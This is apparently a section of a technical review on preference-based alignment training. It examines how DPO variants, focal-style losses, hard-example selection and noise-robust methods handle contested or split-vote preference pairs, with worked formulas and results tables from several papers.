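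Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so one response in each near-tie was still labelled the winner. Chen and colleagues also tried two versions of DPO that allow ties, using statistical models from 1967 and 1970. In the 1967 model, a judge declares a tie when the difference in quality is too small to notice. When the near-ties were labelled as ties, adding them no longer reduced quality and still kept the trained model close to its reference copy. But these pairs were chosen by machine and were similar in quality. The two responses in the flatmate pair differ a great deal, so a difference too small to notice is a poor explanation for the split votes.

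### Focal loss changes the answer

The weights so far stay fixed during training. In focal loss, which computer vision researchers introduced in 2017 to help models detect objects in images, the weight depends on the model's current prediction. If p is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, the loss is

loss = −(1 − p)^g log p

When g = 0, this is ordinary log loss. When g = 2, log loss is multiplied by 0.01 for an answer the model already gives 90% probability and by 0.25 for one it gives 50%. After accounting for how this factor changes with p, the push on a pair at 50% is about 100 times as strong as on one at 90%, compared with five times under log loss.

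On a pair with votes for both sides, the changing factor distorts the result. Suppose a pair splits 80-20 and the model correctly predicts 0.8. Each vote for A now has a factor of 0.2² = 0.04, and each vote for B has a factor of 0.8² = 0.64. The minority's votes count 16 times as much as the majority's, so the prediction moves down from 0.8. For a vote share of q, it settles where

q F(p) = (1 − q) F(1 − p), with F(p) = (1 − p)^g / p − g (1 − p)^(g−1) log p

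For q = 0.8 and g = 2, the solution is p = 0.627, where both sides of the equation are about 0.46. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) uses the same vote as an example and gives around 0.62.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best prediction under focal loss always puts the right answer first, so focal loss does no harm if only the winning response matters. But it is not strictly proper for any g above zero. With two possible answers, its best prediction is too close to 50% unless the true split is even or unanimous. The paper also gives a formula, equivalent to the condition above, that converts the prediction back into the true share without further training.

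The opposite factor has the opposite effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, wanted DPO to spend less effort on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and multiplied the loss by p^g instead, which they report improved results on chat benchmarks. The condition becomes

q R(p) = (1 − q) R(1 − p), with R(p) = p^(g−1) (1 + g log p)

Solving the two conditions gives these predictions.

| True vote | Log loss | Focal loss, g = 2 | Reversed factor, g = 0.05 | Reversed factor, g = 1 |
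|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-40 | 60-40 | 54-46 | 61-39 | Certainty |
| 80-20 | 80-20 | 63-37 | 82-18 | Certainty |
| 90-10 | 90-10 | 69-31 | 92-8 | Certainty |

The figures for g = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, are only local optima. The loss falls to zero if the model becomes completely certain of either answer, because the factor then reduces the loss from votes for the other answer to zero. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach that point, because the model would first have to pass a margin of about 20, or odds of nearly 500 million to one. At g = 1 there is no such barrier, so training pushes the model to certainty, and the answer it becomes certain of may be the wrong one. On a 60-40 vote for A, a model that starts out giving A less than about 47% will become certain of B.

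Under the formula for Liu and colleagues' version, the push at g = 0.05 is strongest at a margin of about −2.2, where the model gives the labelled winner only a 10% chance. The method therefore still emphasises misranked pairs, but less than DPO does, and much less for the worst of them. Liu and colleagues describe it differently, as giving most weight to pairs with margins close to zero.

With soft labels, the main long-run effect of focal loss is to shrink the model's margins. Komisarenko and Kull prove that in two-way choices it acts almost like dividing every margin by a constant, which lies between 2.45 and 3 for g = 2. The constant is about 2.7 for each vote in the table. In DPO, dividing the ideal margin by 2.7 is equivalent to multiplying β by 2.7, which keeps the model closer to its reference copy. With β at 0.1, for example, an 80-20 vote would multiply the reference model's odds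 by about a million under log loss and by about 180 under focal loss. So if the model can fit every pair, focal loss shrinks the margins on all of them and does not single out the contested ones, despite its reputation for focusing on difficult cases.

That caution can be useful. Networks trained on single labels tend to be overconfident on new data, and Komisarenko and Kull, like Charoenphakdee and colleagues, attribute focal loss's good results partly to its caution offsetting that overconfidence. But the two don't reliably cancel, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss gave worse probability estimates than log loss on most of 30 further datasets. With majority labels, focal loss is still lowest when the model is certain, and it only slows the model's approach to certainty.

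Some other methods for reducing the influence of doubtful pairs also change the ideal margin. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) warn that DPO can overfit and then make strong updates on inherently ambiguous pairs. Their first method adds a term inside the sigmoid, equal to the uncertainty of the chosen response's reward minus that of the rejected one. With soft labels, this shifts the ideal margin against whichever response is more uncertain. If both are equally uncertain, the term is zero and has no effect, however contested the pair. Their preferred method multiplies each reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. If both responses are equally uncertain, this divides the ideal margin by that factor, so the method resembles focal loss with a separate setting for each pair.

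### Large networks can outgrow their weights

Training often stops before it has run to completion, and example weights can have a large effect along the way that later disappears. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats and dogs apart, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to that number. Networks trained with different example weights agreed about individual test images at least as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

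The reason is that these networks could classify every training image correctly. Once they do, log loss has no minimum and the margins keep growing. The loss on an example with a large margin is approximately

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so a weight of 256 is equivalent to a head start of log 256, or about 5.5, in the margin. That is a lot when margins are around 2 and very little when they are around 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for simple linear models on data they can separate perfectly, the weights affect how fast training approaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary is.

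The effect of weighting still fades during training when some labels are wrong. When Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the training images in each class, the weights had surprisingly little effect, because the networks memorised the wrong labels too. The same would probably happen with majority labels on contested preference pairs. A large enough model can learn all of them, so a reduced weight only delays the point at which the model becomes certain. Removing examples altogether did have a lasting effect on the networks' predictions, whereas the effect of a weight as small as 1/256 can fade.

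When a linear model can't satisfy all the labels, however, Xu, Ye and Ruan show that the weights continue to influence the solution. A contested pair creates this kind of conflict if its votes enter training separately, since no model can agree with both the six votes for one response and the four for the other. The pair's margin therefore stays finite. But if the model can fit each pair independently, the margin settles at the value that matches the vote share, whatever the weight. The weight therefore has a lasting effect only when the model must trade off fitting one pair against fitting another.

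Later work has looked for ways to keep weights effective throughout training. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, restored some of their influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They considered the penalty an awkward solution because the effect of a weight then depends on an unrelated setting. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to log loss rather than the size of the network. Because log loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, a weight can only add a fixed amount to the margin. They replaced log loss with a loss that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the margin, so that examples with larger weights keep proportionally larger margins. In their image experiments, this improved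 test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted log loss.

The other solution is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps to tell the rare ones apart. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified network shows that weighting changes the order and speed of learning but not the end point.

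Alignment training usually takes place within this early stage. Liu and colleagues, for example, made only one pass through their preference data. Developers usually train BERT, an older language model, on a new task for three or four passes, but in Byrd and Lipton's test of it, the effects of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to stabilize. Example weights therefore probably influence most aligned models, but how much depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Tripling the weight of contested pairs could have a large effect in one training run and hardly any in a longer one.

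## Does extra weight on hard examples help?

Developers who give some preference pairs extra weight usually choose the ones a model finds hard. Machine learning researchers have done something similar for decades. In hard-example mining, a computer vision developer runs a partly trained detector over many images, collects its mistakes and trains the detector on them again. Most patches of a photograph contain only background, so the easy cases would otherwise swamp the informative ones. Focal loss makes the same adjustment automatically.

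Curriculum learning, named in 2009, starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which it sped up training or made models more robust, and others that found little or no benefit. In alignment training, one earlier study found no clear benefit from sorting pairs by prompt length. Another reported improvements but changed other parts of the training at the same time.

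Some researchers call an example hard if the model stays unsure of its label during training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) cites two papers from 2020 as precedents for selecting challenging examples this way. One of them describes a method for finding mislabelled data. A model may struggle with an example because the example is instructive or because its label is wrong, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

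### Why hard examples should teach more

DPO already gives the most weight to the pairs that the model misranks. A pair's weight is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the reward margin, and σ(−m) is 0.98 at a margin of −4, 0.5 at 0 and 0.018 at 4. A developer who can train on only a tenth of the data therefore seems to waste most of that tenth on pairs with large positive margins.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They compare choosing the next training pair at random with always choosing the pair whose current margin is furthest from its correct value. With the best learning rate for each, the second method takes less than half as many steps to reduce the model's error by a given amount. But their proof gives every response its own adjustable parameter and uses the true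 preference probabilities as labels, whereas real preference data have a single winner per pair, which is sometimes the wrong one. Under the proof's conditions, as with the fixed weights in the previous section, choosing hard pairs changes how fast the model reaches the target but not the target itself.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues tested the idea on four preference datasets. They measured difficulty with the implicit margin, the reward margin calculated from a DPO-trained model's probabilities. To select pairs, they used a public Llama 3 model that other researchers had already aligned. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins and trained a small reward model and an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on them.

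The reward models were tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The chatbots were tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a stronger reference model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer responses. The table gives both results as percentages.

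| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | Chatbot: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Qi and colleagues report that training on the hardest tenth of examples beats training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. In their detailed results, which also break RewardBench into four parts and include raw win rates, the hardest tenth is ahead in 18 of 28 comparisons, or 64%. On the overall RewardBench score, it wins on only one of the four datasets.

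Comparing the hardest tenth with a random tenth is a better test of whether hard pairs are more useful for training, because both models see the same amount of data. The hardest tenth gives better results on every dataset. Chatbots trained on it score only about one percentage point higher each time, which could be chance on any single dataset with 805 questions, but the reward models gain between 1.3 and 4 points. On Skywork, even the random tenth gave a better chatbot than the full data, so part of the hardest tenth's improvement over the full data came from training on less.

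The benefit depends on the subject. For all four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the data did better on RewardBench's safety questions than models trained on all of it. This fits the argument that hard pairs mark boundaries, such as the one between helping and refusing. On reasoning questions, the models trained on the hardest tenth did worse for all four datasets. With Skywork, their accuracy was 61%, compared with 84% for the models trained on all the data.

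Some examples also seem too hard to be useful. On SHP, whose labels come from people, the hardest 15% of pairs gave the best overall score, 71.1%. The hardest 10% gave 70.6%, but the hardest 5% gave only 62.8%. Halving the data could explain some of that last drop, but so could bad labels concentrated among the very hardest pairs.

### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair by training four language models, each on ten different samples of UltraFeedback. This dataset has about 61,000 pairs in which GPT-4 rated responses from several language models. For 300 pairs outside the training data, they recorded the training step after which the model's margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in a similar order in every run, despite differences in model size and training data.

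Recording that step for a whole dataset would be slow, so Gao and colleagues used a faster measure. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. These averages correlated with the learning order at about 0.93. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of the data with the lowest losses and trains on it from easy to hard.

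Leaving out the hard pairs and sorting the easy ones raised raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Length-controlled win rates rose by 12 and 7 points. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper, so the size of the gains is less certain. But they found the same pattern in their own runs on four models and two datasets. In those runs, they tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the selected data. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the improvement came from leaving out the hard ones.

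Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels on the hard pairs explained the drop in performance by reversing the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance did not recover, and they conclude that label errors are not the main problem. But reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong before, 70% are wrong afterwards. If people would split evenly on these pairs, either label is arbitrary and reversing it makes no difference on average. The test therefore does not distinguish pairs that are too hard for the model from pairs that people disagree about.

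They also tried a more selective correction, using a reward model to choose which labels to reverse, but this raised Mistral's raw win rate by only 0.6 points. In case the change of material was making the model forget, they mixed random pairs into every stage of the easy-to-hard sequence. Neither this nor changing the learning rate helped.

Gao and colleagues favor the explanation that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and estimated how much of it to train each model on. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Each estimate is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. We would expect this trend if many hard pairs require skills that larger models have, but larger models may also be better at learning from bad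 labels without getting worse elsewhere.

Their examples suggest that both the model's skill and label errors matter. Near the point where a 7-billion-parameter model's performance started to fall, the pairs included a sum with a 15-digit number and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three examples at the top of the difficulty ranking looked mislabelled. In one, the task was to say whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets followed from a text. A rambling response that began "Oh my gosh!" was labelled as better than a plain "Yes." In the three easiest pairs, gushing responses of that kind were labelled as worse.

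Dropping hard pairs also hurt Mistral's math performance, which AlpacaEval 2 doesn't measure. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to missing mathematical examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. If filtering removed difficult safety requests in the same way, a general chat benchmark would be just as unlikely to show what the model had failed to learn.

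### Turning down the misranked pairs

Liu and colleagues used FocalPO, the reversed focal loss from the previous section, to give misranked pairs less weight instead of removing them. They cite earlier research that found DPO rarely corrects pairs the model misranks at the start, even though it gives them the most weight. With Llama-3-8B, FocalPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, the rates were 22.5% and 20.6%.

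Liu and colleagues also tried the ordinary focal factor, which gives more weight to misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. They conclude that models learn more from pairs they already rank correctly. But they used an exponent of 1 for the ordinary factor and only 0.05 for their own, so the two versions differ in strength as well as direction. Differentiating each loss gives the following gradient for a pair.

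| Probability the model gives the labelled winner | DPO | FocalPO, exponent 0.05 | Ordinary focal factor, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ordinary factor barely increases the push on misranked pairs. Its largest effect is to remove four fifths of the push on pairs the model already ranks correctly with 90% confidence. Its poor result may mean those easy pairs were still useful, and is little evidence that misranked pairs are harmful.

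FocalPO reduces a pair's effect on training by 39% relative to DPO when the model gives the labelled winner a 1% chance of being the better response, but by only 7% when the model scores the two responses equally. Near-ties therefore count for more, relative to badly misranked pairs, than they do in DPO. A developer who adopts FocalPO because hard examples seem harmful could end up giving ambiguous pairs a larger share of the training.

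### The same measure with opposite results

Qi and colleagues measure difficulty by implicit margin, while Gao and colleagues measure it by loss. If the same model did the scoring, the pairs with the lowest margins would also have the highest losses, because the loss on a pair, −log σ(m), always falls as the margin m rises. Both groups used UltraFeedback, and in principle Qi and colleagues kept the pairs that Gao and colleagues would discard first.

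Most of these pairs are not near-ties. Qi and colleagues justify their method by the uncertainty at a margin of zero, but they rank pairs by signed margin, so the most negative margins come first. The reward models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments disagreed with about a third of the labels in MultiPref. If the selector disagreed with even a tenth of the labels, it would score the rejected response higher in every pair in the chosen tenth.

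The results probably differ partly because the selectors learned from different data. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss means that a label goes against the pattern in the surrounding data. Qi and colleagues used a model that somebody else had aligned, so a low margin means that a label goes against preferences learned elsewhere. Such a label could be an error, but it could also contain something the model has not learned. Qi and colleagues tried three selectors on Skywork, and all three beat random selection on RewardBench by about three to four points. All three were public models, so the experiment did not test a selector trained on part of the same dataset, as Gao and colleagues' was.

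The selector may also need to resemble the model in training. Gao and colleagues got somewhat worse results when they sorted pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model by a 3-billion-parameter model's losses than when they used the larger model's own ranking.

### Near-ties and reversed pairs

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests the two kinds of hard pair separately. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of 2,000 pairs, chosen for having the most positive margins, margins near zero or the most negative margins. They calculated implicit margins with a model they had trained on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset, and explicit margins with a separate reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model's output.

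| Training pairs | TL;DR (summaries, human labels) | HH (dialogue, human labels) | UltraFeedback (AI labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Explicit margin: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
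| Explicit margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with the most negative implicit margins seriously hurt performance, while training on near-ties was only slightly worse than training on random pairs. TL;DR and HH had 400 test prompts each, so a three-point difference on either could be due to chance. A developer who finds that "hard examples" hurt may therefore be seeing the effect of reversed pairs, which reveals little about ambiguous ones.

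The training curves also cast doubt on the capacity explanation. When the model trained only on the most negative pairs, its loss fell as quickly as on the most positive ones. The model could learn the preferences in the negative pairs, but learning them made its output worse. These pairs probably do harm in a mixed dataset because they contradict the others. On near-ties, the loss levelled off at a higher value, possibly because the differences are subtle or because similar pairs have conflicting labels.

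Deng and colleagues also tested pairs in which the prompt helped to predict both responses by similar amounts. When Llama-3-8B models had already had extensive instruction training, training on these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 that was 3 to 5 points higher than training on random pairs. For less thoroughly trained models of the same size, the win rate was 1.6 points higher than with random pairs on one dataset and half a point lower on the other. A model's previous training may therefore affect which pairs it can use as much as its size does.

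### Two margins that barely agree

Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between explicit and implicit margins on four datasets. But implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely with each other. Part of the conflict in the literature therefore comes from using "margin" for both measures, because a pair can be an easy win for a separate reward model and a near-tie for the language model in training.

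Huang and colleagues argue that such pairs are the best ones to train on. If the reward model sees a large difference and the language model does not, the language model has something to learn. Their score, called alignment potential, is

alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each margin counts. An earlier version without them gave a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, to a pair in which the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points higher and the language model's margin favored the correct one by 5.5. Training would therefore have given heavy weight to a mistake. With the bars, the pair's score is 0.7, which is below average.

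Huang and colleagues selected 40% of the pairs in two datasets by this score. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. Selecting only by large explicit margins or only by small implicit margins also beat random selection, but by less. So a small implicit margin can indicate a useful pair, particularly when separate evidence supports the label.

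Deng and colleagues instead want both margins to be large. Their method, BeeS, turns each margin into a probability that the label is correct and then combines them, assuming that they are independent. Two probabilities of 0.8 give

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

while 0.8 and 0.3 give only 0.63, so one doubtful source is enough to push a pair down the list. With 10% of UltraFeedback selected this way, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.3% for all the data and 12.3% for a random tenth. BeeS was also first or a close second on all three datasets in the table above, while each margin on its own did worse than random selection somewhere.

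In the theory behind BeeS, Deng and colleagues assume that labels come from a true reward difference plus random error, so they treat disagreement as a fault to correct. The error shrinks a reward model's margins towards zero, and BeeS selects pairs with large margins to inflate the model's margins again. But if annotators disagree because they want different things, the smaller margin is accurate. Suppose half of the annotators feel a reward difference of 4 in favour of response A over response B, and the other half feel none. The first group prefers A 98% of the time and the second 50%, so A gets 74% of the overall vote, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.05. Inflating the margin to 2, the average of the two groups' reward differences, would make the model predict 88% agreement instead of 74%.

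### Newer work on hard pairs

By 2026, some researchers were asking how to train on hard pairs instead of whether to keep them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) treats a pair as hard when a language model gave its two responses similar ratings. Such pairs are common in UltraFeedback and another popular dataset, so a strict filter would discard much of the data. The paper's method uses DPO only on the easy pairs. On the hard ones, it trains the model to imitate the chosen response without also training it to avoid the rejected one.

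Imitation works well when both responses are good and rated nearly equally, because the model can learn from one without treating the other as bad. It works less well when annotators' values conflict. In the flatmate case, the model would still learn only from the response that helps, so the four annotators who preferred a refusal would have no influence.

*Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) also uses an easy-to-hard curriculum, in this case for image generation. It starts with pairs whose scores are far apart and gradually adds closer ones. It never uses pairs for which the preference is ambiguous, so that the model doesn't learn the quirks of the reward model that supplied the scores.

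*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) criticizes an existing DPO curriculum for defining difficulty only within each prompt. A judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The best and worst form an easy pair, and the best and second best form a hard one. But the best and worst responses to a delicate request may be harder to tell apart than the top two responses to a simple one. A curriculum built this way could therefore place the most contested requests in its first stage.

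### Whether the findings apply to value conflicts

None of these experiments used records of how several people voted on each pair. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and reward models chose the winners in the datasets that Huang and colleagues used and in one of the two that Liu and colleagues used. SHP, HH and TL;DR contain human preferences, but the experiments used a single winner for each pair. When a model gets a pair wrong, we can't tell from such data whether several people would have agreed on the answer.

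The tests have the same limitation, because a model that had learned to side confidently with the majority on every divisive request could do well on all of them. AlpacaEval 2 and most of Deng and colleagues' comparisons depend on one automated judge, and RewardBench counts one of two responses as better. Even the result most relevant to values, the improvement on RewardBench's safety questions, shows only that hard pairs can help a model find answers that the benchmark's developers considered settled.

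The nine pairs that Gao and colleagues printed to illustrate their ranking contain no moral disagreement. They involve tasks such as punctuation, arithmetic, translation and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Safety datasets contain more relevant requests, but they can hide disagreement. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* starts from pairs in which the chosen response is safe and the rejected one unsafe, so somebody has already decided what counts as safe.

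For these reasons, the success of Selective DPO is not evidence for giving contested pairs less weight, nor are Qi and colleagues' results evidence for giving them more. A direct test would need a dataset that keeps individual votes, such as MultiPref. Researchers could take the pairs that a model misranks, separate those on which the annotators agreed from those on which they split, and change the weight of each group in turn. They would also have to compare the trained model's predictions with the votes on new contested pairs, because a win rate would not show whether the model was too certain about them.

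Until then, selecting pairs by a model's margins is particularly risky when values conflict. Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests like the flatmate one, each with one label. In 60 of them the annotator preferred the response that helps, and in 40 the refusal. If the selector leans towards helping every time, the 40 refusals will have negative margins. Selective DPO would discard those first and could leave data in which everybody seems to favour helping. Keeping the lowest margins, as Qi and colleagues do, would select the refusals first and could make the minority look unanimous. A selector that leans towards refusing would reverse both results. In each case, the model used to measure difficulty also affects which side of the disagreement the next model learns from.

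## What do noise-robust methods do to a split vote?

Developers who select pairs by a model's margins need not say why a label looks wrong. Noise-robust methods rest on an explanation. They assume that each pair has a true preference, and that some recorded labels are the reverse of it because an annotator was tired, clicked carelessly or misread a response. The assumed probability of such a reversal is the flip rate, ε. If a share p of people truly prefer response A, the expected share of recorded votes for A is

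q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Label flips pull every vote towards 50-50. With a flip rate of 0.2, a response that everybody prefers gets only 80% of the votes. Most noise-robust methods try to undo this pull, which is right if the dissenting votes are mistakes. But they apply the same correction to dissenting votes that people would stand by.

### The evidence that flipped labels do harm

To measure the damage, Liang, Chen and colleagues (*ROPO*, 2024) reversed a random 20% or 40% of the labels in several preference datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the altered data. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with those of an older OpenAI model or, for TL;DR summaries, with the dataset's preferred responses. The table shows how often models trained with ordinary DPO won.

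| Dataset and model | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| TL;DR, Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flips can cut the win rate by 30%. The losses in their own table are smaller but still considerable.

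The number of wrong labels in real data is harder to estimate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, attribute the errors to fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained model rates as unlikely, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but 39% in HH and 48% in SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were reversed, they would be barely more accurate than coin tosses, yet the reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on all of SHP scored 70% on RewardBench. Pan and colleagues also treated each response separately instead of in pairs, so Cleanlab may have flagged the labels of good responses that lost narrowly to better ones.

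Better evidence of genuine mistakes comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same annotators check three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and trained a reward model on each set plus some starting data. The starting data alone gave an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators read only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they also had search engines, language models and a detailed protocol. Looking up a fact or running code shouldn't change a vote that rests on someone's values, so much of this gain probably came from correcting mistakes. But the protocol also told annotators what to look for, which may have made their standards more uniform.

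### Turning 60% into 100%

A developer who knows the flip rate can work backwards from the recorded votes to the true share:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the flatmate case, six of ten annotators preferred the response that helps, so q is 0.6. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the "true" support for helping is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. A flip rate of 0.3 gives 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and a rate of 0.4 gives 0.2/0.2, or 100%.

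If four of ten people asked for the capital of France had clicked the wrong button, the model should still give Paris a probability of 100%, and training it to predict 60% would make it needlessly unsure. In the flatmate case, however, the four people who preferred the refusal had understood the request, and none wanted to change their vote on a second reading. The correct flip rate for them is zero, and a developer who assumes 0.4 would train the model on a consensus that doesn't exist.

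The vote alone doesn't determine the flip rate. A true share of 60% with no flips, 75% with a flip rate of 0.3, and 100% with a flip rate of 0.4 all predict six votes in ten. A thousand votes on the pair would give a more precise estimate of q, but would not separate the true share from the flip rate.

If the flip rate is the same for every pair, votes on other pairs can help narrow it down. At a rate of 0.4, even a response that everybody prefers would win by ten votes to none less than 1% of the time, so a dataset with many such unanimous votes rules that rate out. But this check requires several votes per pair, which most datasets lack, and it can't rule out a rate that is high on some pairs and low on others. In practice, developers try several rates and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

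### Smoothing the label or correcting it

Label smoothing is the simplest noise-robust method. It mixes a little of the opposite label into each one. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this version in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. If L(A) is the ordinary DPO loss when A is the labelled winner and L(B) is the loss when B is, the cDPO loss for a vote for A is

loss = (1 − ε) L(A) + ε L(B)

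Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased, so that even on average it does not match the loss on the true labels. The recorded votes already contain flips, and smoothing adds more. They propose a different loss, robust DPO or rDPO, which subtracts the opposite label instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the true labels. When the ten flatmate votes enter training separately, their loss terms combine to p L(A) + (1 − p) L(B), where p is the corrected share from the formula above. The target is therefore 67% at a flip rate of 0.2. The next table gives the prediction that minimizes each loss.

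| Loss and label | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, ten separate votes | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| rDPO, ten separate votes | 67% | 75% | Certainty |
| cDPO, majority label | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| rDPO, majority label | Certainty | Certainty | Certainty |

Both methods assume that some labels are flipped, but they move the prediction in opposite directions from the recorded 60%. With a majority label, cDPO predicts 60% only by coincidence, because at that setting it would also predict 60% for a pair with a unanimous vote.

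rDPO also does not reduce the influence of doubtful labels. Suppose a model gives the labelled winner a probability of 90%. Ordinary DPO pushes it further towards that response with a strength of 0.1. At a flip rate ε of 0.2, cDPO subtracts ε from that strength and so pushes equally hard the other way, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), for a total of 0.43. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO therefore makes larger updates in the wrong direction when a label is wrong. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the larger updates mostly cancel and leave the right result. They estimate that rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is nearly 3 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

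Their main experiment was set up so that the assumption of a true preference held. They trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier chose the better continuation in each pair. They removed pairs whose scores were close and then flipped 40% of the labels. Models trained with DPO scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is fully positive, and those trained with cDPO scored 0.83. Models trained with rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. No pair in this dataset resembled a contested one, because the researchers had removed the near-ties and knew which labels were wrong.

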